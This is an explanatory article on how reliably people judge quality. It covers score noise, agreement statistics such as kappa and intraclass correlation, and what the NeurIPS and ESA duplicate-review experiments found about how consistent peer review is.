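# How reliably people judge quality: peer review, essay grading and wine competitions

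## What does it mean for judgments of quality to be reliable?

Referees advise journals and conferences on which research papers to publish, graders mark student essays, and panels at wine competitions award medals. No instrument directly measures the quality of a paper, an essay or a wine, so people who study these judgments mostly compare one judge's verdict with another judge's verdict on the same item, or with the same judge's verdict on another day. Reliability is how well these verdicts match.

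In 2021 the organisers of NeurIPS, one of the largest machine-learning conferences, had two committees independently review a tenth of the submissions. For 23% of those papers, one committee recommended acceptance and the other rejection, according to *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary as the Field Has Grown?* (2023).

A split like that could have happened because one committee was stricter overall, because the reviewers had different views of what good research looks like, or because someone read the paper at the end of a long day and scored it lower than they would have a week later. We can't tell from the two verdicts alone which of these happened or which committee was right.

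Repeatability is how closely a judge's scores match when the judge unknowingly scores the same item again. Agreement, which some writers call consensus or concordance, is how closely different judges' scores match on the same items. Validity is how well a judgment corresponds to something outside the judging, such as how many citations a paper later receives.

Judges can score consistently and agree with each other without judging quality accurately. Suppose a wine judge unknowingly scores by the weight of the bottle. That judge's scores will be very repeatable, and if a colleague has the same habit, the two will also agree. However many times these two re-scored the wines, their scores would not show whether heavier bottles hold better wine.

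### What goes into a score

A simple model keeps the possible sources of a score apart:

score = shared quality + judge's offset + individual taste + occasion noise

Shared quality is the part of an item's score that all judges in a pool would give it. A judge's offset is how harsh or lenient that judge is across all items. Individual taste is the part of a judge's stable opinion of an item that other judges do not share. Occasion noise is the part of a judge's score for the same item that changes from one time to the next.

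Suppose an essay's shared quality is 70 out of 100. The grader is a little harsh (−4), likes this style of argument (+3), and is in a hurry today (−2), so the essay gets 67. If the same grader graded it again on a better day, with occasion noise of +3 instead of −2, it would get 72, even though neither the essay nor the grader's opinions had changed.

Daniel Kahneman, Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein use a similar division in their book on noise in human judgment. As strategy+business' *How noisy is your company* summarises it, level noise is differences between people's average responses, pattern noise is differences in how people respond to specific cases, and occasion noise is variation in one person's responses. A radiologist who reads the same mammogram differently on different days shows occasion noise. Next Big Idea Club's *Noise* mentions tiredness, bad moods and hurry as causes.

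Calling all three "noise" makes sense in a courtroom, where a defendant's sentence shouldn't depend on which judge is free, but less sense for wine. A drinker who has always disliked oak isn't making a mistake, and the most useful critic for that drinker may be one who dislikes it too. Individual taste therefore counts as error for some purposes and as information for others, though occasion noise is hard to defend for any purpose.

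Shared quality depends on which judges are in the pool. Sommeliers and supermarket shoppers could have quite different shared opinions of the same bottle, and neither opinion has to match the wine's true worth.

Nobody observes the four parts directly. A researcher sees only the total and has to choose a design that pulls the parts apart. The cleanest case is the repeated item: pour a judge the same wine twice without saying so. Shared quality, offset and taste are the same both times, so any difference between the two scores is occasion noise. (If the judge recognises the wine and recalls the first score, the test fails, which is why the repeat has to be blind.)

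Estimating shared quality takes several judges per item. When every judge scores every item, a judge's average across all the items shows that judge's offset, and an item's average across all the judges estimates its shared quality. Each pairing of judge and item also has a remainder that these averages don't explain. Ten Hove, Jorgensen and van der Ark, in *Updated Guidelines on Selecting an Intraclass Correlation Coefficient for Interrater Reliability* (2022), point out that when each judge has scored each item only once, this remainder combines the judge's particular reaction to the item with random error, and the two can't be separated. For example, a reviewer who gives a paper a surprisingly low score may hold a firm minority view or may have scored it higher on another day.

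The problem is worse when every item has its own set of judges, as in much peer review, because offset can't be separated from the remainder either. A decent paper that drew two harsh reviewers then looks the same as a weak paper that drew two average ones.

Separating all four parts takes several judges who each score the same items more than once. *Inter-rater agreement in trait judgements from faces* (Kramer, Mileva and Ritchie, 2018) did this with photographs. Each rater scored 200 faces on a single trait, then scored the same faces again. For attractiveness, trustworthiness and dominance, individual taste accounted for about as much of the variation as shared opinion did. With only one round of ratings, the researchers could not have distinguished individual taste from inconsistency.

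Voices give an even more lopsided result. In *Appreciation of singing and speaking voices is highly idiosyncratic*, each listener's two sets of ratings correlated at 0.49 on average, with individual listeners ranging from −0.13 to 0.78. Individual taste accounted for 59% to 75% of the variation that stayed stable over time, depending on the kind of singing or speech. The range rises to between 80% and 90% if taste also includes each listener's offset, meaning their tendency to give high or low scores overall. It isn't obvious whether it should, because someone who gives high scores all round may enjoy voices more than other people do, or may just like the top end of the scale. For this reason, *Idiosyncratic and shared contributions shape impressions from voices and faces* left the offset out of its estimates of taste.

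### Putting a number on agreement

Percentage agreement is the share of items on which two judges give the same verdict, from 0% to 100%. It is easy to understand and easy to be fooled by. Suppose two reviewers each go through 200 papers and each accept a quarter of them:

| | B accepts | B rejects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A accepts | 25 | 25 | 50 |
| A rejects | 25 | 125 | 150 |
| Total | 50 | 150 | 200 |

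If two reviewers each accept a quarter of 200 papers and make the same decision on 150 of them, they agree 75% of the time. If they had each picked their quarter at random, they would on average both accept 6.25% of the papers (0.25 × 0.25) and both reject 56.25% (0.75 × 0.75), so they would agree on 62.5% by chance.

Kappa, which the psychologist Jacob Cohen introduced in 1960, corrects for this. It takes the agreement beyond chance and divides it by the most there could have been:

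kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Here kappa is (0.75 − 0.625) / (1 − 0.625), or 0.33, so the two reviewers' agreement is a third of the way from chance to perfect. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means no more agreement than chance would give, and a negative value means less than chance.

Most of the 75% agreement in the table came from rejections. Of the 50 papers that A accepted, B accepted only 25. Vanbelle, Hernandez Engelhart and Blix (2025), in *Measuring Agreement in Diagnostics*, describe separate measures of agreement for positive and negative verdicts, which here are 50% for acceptances and 83% for rejections. When most items fail, it is easy to agree on failures, and those agreements make up most of the overall percentage. Bland, in *Assessing agreement using Cohen’s kappa*, gives a more extreme example, in which one observer says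 "no" to everything and another says "no" 80% of the time. They agree on 80% of items, but their kappa is 0.

Kappa depends on how common each verdict is, even when the judges' skill stays fixed. Under a simple model of Bland's, two judges who each classify an item correctly 90% of the time will agree on 82% of items, regardless of how many are truly good. If half the items are good, their kappa is 0.64. If only one in ten is, it drops to 0.39. Comparing the kappa of a selective conference with that of a generous one is therefore risky. Kappa also depends on how chance agreement is defined. Vanbelle and colleagues list a version that assumes each judge tosses a fair coin, which would give 0.50 instead of 0.33 for the table above.

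Plain kappa also treats all disagreements alike, which suits grades poorly because two graders who give an essay 4 and 5 are much closer than two who give it 1 and 6. Cohen (1968), in *Weighted kappa*, introduced partial credit for near misses. Quadratic weighted kappa, the version common in essay grading, penalises a disagreement by the square of its size, so gaps of one, two and three points carry penalties of 1, 4 and 9. The statistic is 1 minus the ratio of the total observed penalty to the total expected by chance. As with plain kappa, 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means chance-level agreement, and negative values are possible.

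For scores on a longer scale, researchers often use correlation, which runs from −1 to 1 and measures how far two sets of scores rise and fall together. Correlation ignores any constant offset between judges. If one judge always scores ten points below another, their correlation is 1, though they never give the same score. Koo and Li (2016), in *A Guideline of Selecting and Reporting Intraclass Correlation Coefficients for Reliability Research*, consider it a poor measure of reliability for that reason.

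They prefer the intraclass correlation, which is the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between the items. It runs from 0 to 1, although estimates from small samples can fall below zero. Variance measures how widely a quantity spreads, and if the four parts of the score model are unrelated, their variances add up. In an invented example, shared quality contributes 4 units of variance, offset 1, taste 3 and occasion noise 2, for a total of 10. The intraclass correlation for a single judge is then 4/10, or 0.40. If only the ranking of the items matters, offset drops out of the total and the figure becomes 4/9, or 0.44. This second figure is also the single-judge reliability, which is the expected correlation between two individual judges' scores before any averaging.

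Repeatability can be calculated from the same units. When one judge scores the items twice, shared quality and the judge's taste both stay the same, so the two sets of scores should correlate at (4 + 3)/9, or 0.78. The difference between 0.78 and 0.44 is the contribution of taste. Readers can therefore learn much more from a study that reports both figures than from one that reports only one.

Two features of the intraclass correlation often cause confusion. One is that averaging raises it. The mean score of 20 judges from this invented pool would have a reliability of 0.94, because taste and occasion noise mostly cancel out across 20 people, but the scores of any two judges would still correlate at 0.44. Kramer and colleagues complain that studies of first impressions routinely report the averaged figure as though it showed that people agree.

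Reliability also depends on how much the items differ in quality. Suppose someone removes the obviously good and obviously bad entries before judging starts, and the variance of shared quality falls from 4 to 1. Single-judge reliability then falls from 0.44 to about 0.17, even though the same judges are working just as carefully. A low figure may therefore reflect the similarity of the items as much as the judges' scoring.

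Verbal labels for these numbers are best ignored. A kappa of 0.45 is "moderate" on the Landis and Koch scale that Bland reproduces, while an intraclass correlation of 0.45 is "poor" by Koo and Li's rule of thumb. Ten Hove and colleagues warn that the label for a single dataset can range from poor to almost perfect, depending on which coefficient the researcher picks.

### From reliability to validity

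Low repeatability limits validity because occasion noise is random and so can't correlate with citations, sales or anything else outside the judge. With a repeatability of 0.49, the average in the study of voices, about half of the variation in a judge's scores is noise. Even if the stable half followed some outside measure perfectly, the correlation between a single score and that measure could not exceed 0.70, the square root of 0.49. If the stable half correlated with the measure at a more believable 0.5, the observed correlation would be only 0.35. A researcher who found that correlation might conclude that the judge knew little, when the judge's inconsistency was part of the problem.

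Repeatability also limits agreement, since a judge who can't match their own earlier scores is unlikely to match anyone else's. Kramer and colleagues treat self-agreement as an upper bound on the agreement to expect between people. Low agreement may therefore come from poor repeatability, which is worth checking before concluding that the judges hold different opinions.

High agreement among judges is weaker evidence of accuracy than it looks, because any mistake they all make is counted as shared quality. Faces are the standard example. People agree to a fair extent about who looks trustworthy, but Kramer and colleagues note that the evidence for the accuracy of such impressions is limited. Disagreement doesn't prove error either. A reviewer with unusual but stable opinions might predict a paper's influence better than the rest of the committee, and would still lower the committee's agreement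 scores. Only a comparison with an independent measure, such as the paper's later influence, can show whether that has happened.

These distinctions matter for AI because developers train chatbots partly on people's choices between alternative answers, a method called preference learning. Each choice reflects what most people would prefer, the individual's own taste, and that person's state at the time, which produces occasion noise. If one person has compared each pair of answers only once, the developer cannot separate these three influences. A system that predicted every recorded choice correctly would have to predict the occasion noise too.

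## How much of a conference programme would change if its papers were reviewed again?

About half of it, judging by the 2021 NeurIPS experiment and a smaller one that the conference ran in 2014. Both times, each of the two committees rejected about half of the papers that the other had accepted. (The conference went by the name NIPS in 2014, so much of the commentary is about "the NIPS experiment".)

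### Two ways to build two committees

In 2014 the conference received 1,678 submissions, and its program chairs, the two researchers in charge of reviewing, picked 170 at random to be reviewed twice. They split the reviewers at random into two committees. They divided the area chairs, who oversee the reviewing of each paper, by hand so that both committees had experts on every subject. Each of the 170 papers went through the whole process in both committees, with separate reviewers, discussions and author replies. The conference accepted a paper if either committee recommended it (Cortes and Lawrence, 2021, *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review*).

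Reviewers didn't know which papers were duplicates, but area chairs did. Cortes and Lawrence told the chairs to give these papers no special treatment, but they admit that some chairs may have been a little kinder to the papers anyway.

Submissions had grown to 9,122 by 2021. In the experiment reported in *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (2023), that year's program chairs, Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, formed a new pair of committees for each selected paper instead of splitting the whole reviewing body in two. They assigned each paper two area chairs and twice the usual number of reviewers, made a copy of it, and divided these people at random between the two copies. The area chairs reported to different senior area chairs, so no senior area chair handled both copies. This time the committees didn't know about the experiment, and the copies carried ID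 numbers from withdrawn abstracts so that the numbering wouldn't reveal them.

A paper got in if one committee accepted it and the other found no "fatal flaw", such as an error in a major result that the authors couldn't easily fix. The rule added 92 papers to the programme and raised the acceptance rate from 24.6% to 25.6%.

The 2021 design is better. In 2014 every comparison depended on a single division of the reviewers, so putting the harsher reviewers in one half would have affected all the results. That seems not to have happened, since one half accepted 43 papers and the other 44. The 2021 experiment averaged over hundreds of divisions, kept the area chairs blind, and had five times as many papers.

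### What the committees decided

Four of the 170 papers in 2014 dropped out during the process, leaving 166. In 2021, 882 duplicated papers were still under review when authors received their first reviews.

| | 2014 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Both committees accepted | 22 | 99 |
| Only one committee accepted | 43 (22 and 21) | 203 (107 and 96) |
| Both committees rejected | 101 | 462 |
| Authors withdrew after seeing reviews | not counted | 118 |
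| Total | 166 | 882 |

The committees therefore disagreed on 25.9% of papers in 2014 and 23.0% in 2021. The main text of Cortes and Lawrence's paper gives 25.0% for 2014, but this looks like a mistake, because 43 divided by 166 is 0.259, the figure in their appendix.

A disagreement rate of about a quarter sounds tolerable, and it was close to what people had expected. Before the 2014 results came out, Cortes predicted 25%, Lawrence predicted 20%, and the median guess on a public forecasting site was around 30%. But the same result surprised people when it was expressed as a share of the accepted papers.

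Accept precision is the probability that a paper accepted by one committee would be accepted by an independent second one. In 2014 one committee accepted 43 papers, and the other accepted 22 of those, or 51%. The second committee accepted 44 papers, and the first accepted 22 of those, or 50%. Pooling the two gives 50.6%. In 2021 the pooled figure was 198 of 401, or 49.4%, so the other committee rejected 50.6% of accepted papers. Huang (2026) warns in *The Review Lottery* that this rejection rate is easy to confuse with the 2014 accept precision, which is also 50.6% by coincidence.

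Rejections were much more repeatable than acceptances. A paper that one committee rejected had a 17.5% chance of acceptance by the other in 2014 and a 14.9% chance in 2021. Accepted papers had about even odds of getting the same decision from the other committee.

### How much better than chance?

If two committees each accept a share *a* of the papers at random, the probability that they disagree on a paper is 2 × *a* × (1 − *a*), since either one could be the committee that accepts it. The 2021 committees accepted 22.7% of papers on average, so if they had chosen at random, they would have disagreed on 2 × 0.227 × 0.773, or 35.1%, of papers. For 2014, when the acceptance rate was a quarter, the same calculation gives 37.5%.

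Beygelzimer and colleagues report how far the real disagreement fell below these baselines: 35% below in 2021 and 31% below in 2014. They call this the relative improvement over the random baseline, but it is in effect a kappa. The formula for kappa can be rearranged to use disagreement instead of agreement:

kappa = 1 − (observed disagreement / chance disagreement)

Kappa is about 0.345 for 2021 (1 − 23.0/35.1) and 0.31 for 2014 (1 − 25.9/37.5). The 2014 figure assumes that the committees accepted a quarter of the papers. They accepted slightly more, and using their exact acceptance rates gives 0.33. In both years, the committees were about a third of the way from random selection to perfect agreement.

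The same percentage applies to the share of one committee's accepted papers that the other rejected. That share was 50.6%, which is 35% below the 77.3% expected from random committees at the 2021 acceptance rate. Both comparisons describe the same result, so they shouldn't count as two pieces of evidence.

The 2014 and 2021 figures treat withdrawn papers differently, so they don't show a small improvement between the two years. In 2021, authors withdrew 118 of the duplicated papers after seeing their reviews, and Beygelzimer and colleagues count all of them as agreements. That is defensible, because authors mostly withdrew when both copies were heading for rejection, but the 2014 count covers only papers that completed the process. Huang calculates that the committees disagreed on 26.6% of the 764 papers that received two decisions in 2021. For these papers, kappa falls to 0.31. Accept precision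 doesn't change, because neither committee had accepted any of the withdrawn papers.

*Revisiting the Revisit of the 2014 NeurIPS Experiment* (Lawrence, 2024) describes the two sets of results as broadly the same, which seems right. Neither version of the 2021 figure supports the common complaint that reviewing had become more random as the conference grew fivefold, though the 2014 sample was too small to rule out a moderate change in either direction.

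### How firm is "about half"?

The 2014 estimate of accept precision, the share of accepted papers that would be accepted again, isn't very firm on its own. The experiment covered 166 papers, but accept precision depends only on the accepted ones, and each committee accepted just over 40. If both committees had accepted four of the 43 papers they disagreed on, accept precision would have been 57%.

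Cortes and Lawrence estimated accept precision, the share of accepted papers that a second committee would also accept. They gave each paper one of three outcomes (both accept, split, both reject), treated every combination of probabilities for those outcomes as equally likely at first, and updated on the 166 results. Their estimate was 51%, plus or minus 13 points. In his 2015 talk *Peer Review and The NIPS Experiment*, Lawrence therefore said that a second committee would keep between 38% and 64% of the programme. Random selection would keep 25%, well below that range.

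The first widely read analysis was more pessimistic. In a guest post on the experiment, Price (2014) estimated that most accepted papers would fail a second review. The committees had disagreed on 43 papers and had a target acceptance rate of 22.5%. At that rate, each committee would have accepted 37 or 38 papers, and the other would have rejected 21 or 22 of them, or about 57%, with a 95% interval of 40% to 75%. In *The NIPS experiment*, the machine-learning researcher John Langford (2015) called the share of accepted papers that a second review would reject "arbitrariness". He put it at about 60%, compared with about 78% for purely random decisions.

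Both figures were too high for the duplicated papers, because the committees had accepted more of them than the target implied. Cortes and Lawrence found that chance could have produced the extra acceptances, though lenient area chairs might also explain them. Price's number is still quoted as a 43% overlap between the two committees.

The 2014 data are consistent with 43%, which is within Lawrence's range. The 2021 experiment is more useful here because its committees accepted 22.7% of papers, almost exactly the rate Price had assumed, and kept 49.4% of each other's choices (95% interval 43% to 55%, according to Huang). It is fair to say that about half the programme would change, but neither experiment supports the claim that most of it would.

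### The cost of being selective

Most accepted papers at NeurIPS get a poster. A few also earn a talk, called an oral, or a lesser distinction called a spotlight. In 2021, area chairs could mark a recommended decision as one that the conference could "bump" up or down a level. Beygelzimer and colleagues used these marks to work out what would have happened if the conference had been stricter or more generous.

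| What each committee accepts | Acceptance rate | Papers on which committees split | Accepted papers the other committee would reject | Improvement over chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Orals and spotlights only | 3.1% | 5.4% | 88.8% | 8% |
| Actual choices, minus posters marked "can be bumped down" | 16.0% | 20.3% | 63.2% | 25% |
| Actual choices | 22.7% | 23.0% | 50.6% | 35% |
| Actual choices, plus rejections marked "can be bumped up" | 34.4% | 29.4% | 42.7% | 35% |

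(The paper prints 5.8% for the split rate in the top row, but its own decision table gives 48 papers out of 882, or 5.4%, and that is the number consistent with an 8% improvement.)

When a conference accepts a smaller share of submissions, two committees reviewing the same submissions disagree on fewer of them, but a larger share of the papers they accept differs. At a very selective conference, the committees could agree on 95% of submissions and still accept almost entirely different papers.

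Much of the change follows arithmetically from the share of submissions that are good. Suppose the committees behave like the judges in Bland's model, who are each right 90% of the time. If half of the submissions are good, a second committee would reject 18% of the papers that the first accepted. If only one in ten is good, it would reject 50%, even though the committees are just as accurate. Bad submissions are then so numerous that they make up half of the accepted papers, and the second committee would reject most of them. Lawrence made this point in the 2015 talk. He added that the quality of real papers is a continuum rather than a split between good and bad, and that the cutoff often falls where a great many papers are close in quality.

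Ethics flags, another rare verdict, were also inconsistent in 2021. One set of committees flagged 23 of the duplicated papers for an ethics check and the other flagged 22, but only three papers were on both lists.

Arithmetic may not be the whole explanation for orals and spotlights. The 88.8% in the table covers every paper that the other committee left out of the top tier, including any it accepted as posters. All six papers that one committee recommended for an oral got a poster from the other. But according to the chairs' first report, *The NeurIPS 2021 Consistency Experiment*, the other committee rejected more than half of the papers recommended for a spotlight (13 of 25 in one direction and 13 of 23 in the other).

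The other committee rejected outright 26 of the 54 orals and spotlights (48%) and 177 of the 347 posters (51%). Papers in the top tier were therefore only slightly more likely than posters to survive a second review, though the gap should have been much larger if they were papers that almost anyone would accept. Beygelzimer and colleagues suggest that choosing papers to highlight may be more subjective than scoring them, because the people choosing also consider things like whether a paper will interest a broad audience.

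They conclude that making NeurIPS much more selective would make its decisions more arbitrary, while accepting more papers might not help much. The last two rows of the table support the second conclusion. Raising the acceptance rate from 23% to 34% leaves the improvement over chance at 35%, and the share of accepted papers that would change falls only from 51% to 43%.

Langford warned in 2015 against treating low arbitrariness as a goal in itself. A conference could eliminate arbitrariness by accepting every paper whose file produces a checksum with a certain ending, because every committee would then make the same choices without reading the papers.

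### Why the committees split

Some of the 203 splits in 2021 were only slight disagreements. One committee might have rejected a paper that the other accepted as a poster but marked as one that could be bumped down. Or one might have accepted a paper as an ordinary poster while the other rejected it but marked it "can be bumped up". Counting both kinds of pair as consistent removes roughly 60 splits and lowers the split rate from 23.0% to 16.0%.

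The 16.0% isn't comparable with the 35.1% expected by chance, though, because a looser definition of agreement would also have made random committees agree more often. The marks were also a bit unreliable. When the chairs later moved a paper from poster to rejection, area chairs didn't always update its mark, and at least nine papers ended up as rejections that could be "bumped down".

Beygelzimer and colleagues then showed the area chairs and senior area chairs what the other committee had written, and asked what they thought had happened. They got answers about 99 of the 203 papers. In 48% of responses, the respondent thought the paper was borderline and there had been no real disagreement. In 45%, the respondent stood by their own committee's decision. In the other 7%, the respondent thought the other committee had been right.

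The written comments mostly described three situations. Sometimes one committee was in a more generous mood or more excited about the work, which one area chair called "noise on the decision frontier". Sometimes experts really disagreed about how much a contribution was worth or how serious its limitations were. And sometimes one committee found a problem that the other had missed, such as a wrong proof, a flawed method or very similar earlier work.

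Two committees can reasonably disagree about the value of a contribution, but a committee that misses a broken proof has made a mistake that more careful reading could have prevented. The survey doesn't show how common each situation was, because both committees responded for only 18 papers and the respondents were judging decisions they had already defended.

On 24 papers, the two committees were also each unanimous but reached opposite verdicts. Agreement within a committee evidently doesn't guarantee that another committee would reach the same verdict.

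Authors may have caused some of the splits. They were supposed to answer both sets of reviews independently, but some told the chairs that they would write a detailed reply only for the copy with the higher scores. For 50 papers, the authors responded only to the reviews of the higher-scoring copy. Only two of those papers were in the programme, so complete neglect of one copy can explain very few of the 203 splits.

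The committees accepted 22.7% of duplicated papers, compared with 25.8% of papers outside the experiment, a gap too large to attribute to chance. Beygelzimer and colleagues suspect that the submitting authors' behaviour caused it. Half-hearted replies to reviewers could have mattered more than behaviour that is easier to count.

### Are any papers certain to get in?

Accept and reject decisions alone can't show whether luck affects every paper to some degree or decides only those in the middle. Price illustrated this in 2014 with several models. In the simplest, every committee reliably rejects the worst half of the submissions and tosses a coin for the rest. For 166 papers, that predicts about 21 joint acceptances, 41 or 42 splits and 104 joint rejections, close to the actual counts of 22, 43 and 101. But Price's reading of the results also fit a nearly opposite model, in which 7% of papers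 are certain to get in and the rest are decided at random.

In 2018, Hannah Bast, a computer scientist at the University of Freiburg, ran a smaller experiment that helps to separate these possibilities. She had two 12-person committees each review all 51 submissions to the track for more practical work at the European Symposium on Algorithms (ESA). She matched the committees for seniority, gender, continent and research area (Bast, 2018, *The ESA 2018 Track B Experiment*).

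Each committee accepted 11 papers. Together they accepted 15 different papers, so both chose the same seven, an overlap of 64%. Bast's later article in Communications of the ACM, *From the NIPS Experiment to the ESA Experiment*, gives 58%, which would be the overlap if each committee had accepted its top 12. The committees disagreed on eight of the 51 papers, which gives a kappa of about 0.54.

ESA's overlap of 7 out of 11 is clearly above the NeurIPS figure, but with so few papers it is weak evidence that ESA's reviewers agree more. One more or one fewer shared paper would change the overlap by nine percentage points, and a standard 95% interval runs from about 35% to 85%. Bast also expects most conferences to do worse, because ESA's reviewers come from a fairly tight-knit field and Bast, as chair, took unusual care to chase up people who hadn't replied in the discussions.

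Reviewers scored papers from −2 to +2, and Bast called a paper a clear accept if every reviewer on a committee gave it +2. Nine papers were clear accepts for at least one of the two committees. Only two were clear accepts for both, and four of the other seven were rejected by the second committee.

The committees did agree on clear rejects, which were papers with at least one −2 and no positive scores. One committee had 20 of them and the other had 17, and neither considered accepting any of the other's clear rejects. This looks much more like Price's coin-toss model than the one with guaranteed acceptances, as do the 2021 results for NeurIPS spotlights. Committees seem able to recognise a large group of papers that don't belong in the programme, but they don't agree on a top group that should be accepted.

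### Since 2021

No conference appears to have repeated the full experiment since. In October 2026 Huang still counted the two NeurIPS trials as the only direct measurements, leaving out ESA's much smaller one. Other conferences have randomised parts of their reviewing to answer different questions. Google Research's *Understanding Bias in Peer Review* describes a 2017 trial at the web-search conference WSDM that measured bias towards famous names and institutions. Two reviewers of each paper could see the authors' names and two couldn't.

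Recent trials have focused on AI assistance in reviewing. At ICML 2026, another large machine-learning conference, the organisers randomly assigned reviewers either to a ban on language models or to a policy that allowed limited help. Dudík (2026), in *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review*, reports almost no effect on scores or final decisions. But many reviewers ignored the rules, and 22.5% of survey respondents under the ban said they had used a language model. NeurIPS planned a 2026 experiment that gives reviewers no AI help, open-ended help or structured help, depending on the paper. Neither experiment has two committees decide on the same paper, so neither can update the 2021 figure.

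Submissions to NeurIPS rose from 9,467 in 2020 to 21,575 in 2025, according to The Decoder's *Over 100 fake citations slip through peer review at top AI conference*.

Huang tried to fill this gap with a simulation. ICLR, a third large machine-learning conference, makes its reviews public, and Huang collected 134,912 of them, covering 36,113 papers from 2017 to 2025. From the scores, Huang estimated how much papers differ in quality and how much reviewers of the same paper disagree. Huang then used those estimates to simulate two committees scoring each paper, and converted the scores into decisions with a rule fitted to ICLR's real ones. The simulated committees disagreed on 20% to 25% of papers, depending on the year.

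When Huang compared the method with the real 2021 experiment, the simulated committees agreed too often. With four reviewers each, they disagreed on 21.9% of papers, while the real committees disagreed on 26.6% of the papers that received decisions. This is possibly because the simulation applied its decision rule mechanically, while real area chairs use their own judgment. NeurIPS's *Reflections on the 2025 Review Process from the Program Committee Chairs* (2025) describes area chairs who fought for papers over reviewers' objections, and highly rated papers that were rejected after an area chair found serious problems. Adding randomness to the simulated decisions raised the disagreement rate to 25.7%.

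Huang found no reliable trend in disagreement at ICLR over the nine years. With committees of two reviewers, it seemed to rise by 0.62 percentage points a year, but about two-thirds of the rise disappeared when Huang included withdrawn papers. The simulation is also better at ruling out reliable reviewers than unreliable ones. When Huang made the simulated reviewers about twice as noisy as the ICLR scores suggested, the committees split on 25.6% of papers, which still fits the 2021 result. If reviewing at NeurIPS has become noisier since 2021, this method could easily miss it.

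## How much of a reviewer's score is opinion that other reviewers do not share?

Cortes and Lawrence estimated from the 2014 NeurIPS scores that about half of a reviewer's score is opinion that other reviewers do not share. But the scores that two committees gave the same papers suggest a larger share, nearer 70%, as do most studies of journals and research funders.

### The calibration model

Reviewers at the 2014 conference scored each paper from 1 to 10. A 6 meant slightly above the threshold for acceptance and a 5 meant slightly below it. Some people use a scale like this more harshly than others, so the conference's chairs have adjusted reviewers' scores since at least 2005. Cortes and Lawrence did it with a model that splits every score into three parts:

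score = shared quality + reviewer's offset + remainder

Although one part of the score is called "objective quality", it is defined as whatever is common to all the reviewers. The rest combines individual taste with occasion noise, which is the variation in a reviewer's judgment from one occasion to another. These two can't be separated because no reviewer scored the same paper twice.

The conference had 1,678 papers, 1,474 reviewers and only about 6,000 scores, too few to estimate every part of every score. Cortes and Lawrence assumed that each part follows a bell curve, and used pairs of scores to estimate how widely it varies. When two reviewers score the same paper, their scores have only the paper's shared quality in common, so how strongly such scores rise and fall together gives the variance of shared quality. When one reviewer scores two papers, the scores have only the reviewer's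 offset in common, which gives the variance of the offsets in the same way. The rest of the variance belongs to the remainder.

| Part of the score | Variance | Typical size in points (standard deviation) | Share of total variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared quality | 1.28 | 1.13 | 45.9% |
| Reviewer's offset | 0.24 | 0.49 | 8.6% |
| Remainder | 1.27 | 1.13 | 45.5% |

Calibration removes the offset, which leaves a variance of 2.55 (1.28 + 1.27). The remainder accounts for 1.27 of that, or 49.8%, which is the basis for the claim that about half of a calibrated score is subjective. The claim is about variation between scores, so it doesn't mean that a 6 is made up of three points of quality and three points of opinion. A typical remainder of 1.1 points is enough to turn a 5 into a 6.

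Cortes and Lawrence don't find the figure surprising, since reviewers have to judge novelty as well as rigour. They also suspect that the review form contributed, because it asked for a single score to cover quality, clarity, originality and significance. Two reviewers could agree on all four and still give different scores because they weighted them differently.

The researchers simulated a conference to test whether this much individual opinion would explain why the 2014 committees agreed on only half of the accepted papers. Each simulated committee had three reviewers per paper and accepted 23% of the papers. Over 100,000 samples, accept precision (the share of one committee's accepted papers that the other also accepted) was about 63%, or 61% to 62% in other passages of the paper, compared with about 50% for the real committees.

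Cortes and Lawrence consider the simulation compatible with the 2014 result. The margin of error on that result extended up to 64%, and the simulation left out the discussions between reviewers, authors and chairs, which may have made its estimate optimistic. The 2021 experiment weakens the first argument because it found almost the same accept precision with five times as many papers, and Huang's interval for it only goes up to 55%. Chance is a poor explanation for the gap between the simulation and the 2014 result, unless reviewers had become much more subjective by 2021.

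### Averages should agree more than single reviews do

Cortes and Lawrence also checked the model against the papers that both committees scored. The two committees' average calibrated scores for these papers correlated at 0.55, with a standard error of 0.065. The model predicts 0.50 (1.28 / 2.55), which they describe as consistent with the observed correlation.

But the model's 0.50 is the expected correlation between two single reviews, while the observed 0.55 is a correlation between averages of three or more. Averages should correlate much more strongly, because the reviewers' individual opinions partly cancel out. Cortes and Lawrence don't calculate how much more strongly, but the variances in the table are enough to do so. Averaging three reviews leaves the variance of shared quality at 1.28 and cuts the remaining variance to a third, or 0.42. The expected correlation between averages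 is therefore 1.28 / (1.28 + 0.42), or 0.75. The observed 0.55 is about three standard errors lower.

The calculation also works backwards, so if averages of three reviews correlate at *R*, single reviews correlate at *R* / (3 − 2*R*). The 2014 correlation of 0.55 gives 0.29 for single reviews. Beygelzimer and colleagues report that the committees' average initial scores correlated at 0.575 in 2021, which gives 0.31. Single-judge reliability at NeurIPS was therefore probably about 0.3 rather than 0.5, which means that about 70% of the variation in scores is not shared between reviewers.

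Accept precision leads to the same answer. Suppose that average scores follow a bell curve and that each committee simply accepts the top 23%:

| | If single reviews correlate at 0.50 | If single reviews correlate at 0.29 | Observed in 2014 | Observed in 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation between averages of three | 0.75 | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.575 |
| Accept precision | 62% | 49% | 51% | 49% |

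The simulation's 63% was too high and 0.55 is too low because both results depend on individual reviews agreeing more closely than they did.

The 0.3 is approximate. The 2014 data alone are compatible with anything from about 0.2 to 0.4. The 2021 sample is larger, but its figure would be 0.25 instead of 0.31 if every paper had four reviews instead of three. But Beygelzimer and colleagues used unadjusted scores, so differences in reviewers' harshness count as disagreement. Adjusting for harshness might raise the 0.31 by a few hundredths.

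### Why the model might overstate agreement

The model estimates shared quality from how closely the reviewers of one copy of a paper agree with each other. Its estimate therefore also includes any influence that makes those reviewers agree more but does not affect the other committee.

Discussion can bring the members of a panel into agreement with each other but not with other panels. Carnes and Pier (2017), in *Studying NIH Grant Peer Review*, describe an extreme case from the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of medical research. They measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which can be read like kappa. Alpha was 0.08 among individual reviewers. After discussion, it was 0.67 within panels but −0.05 between panels.

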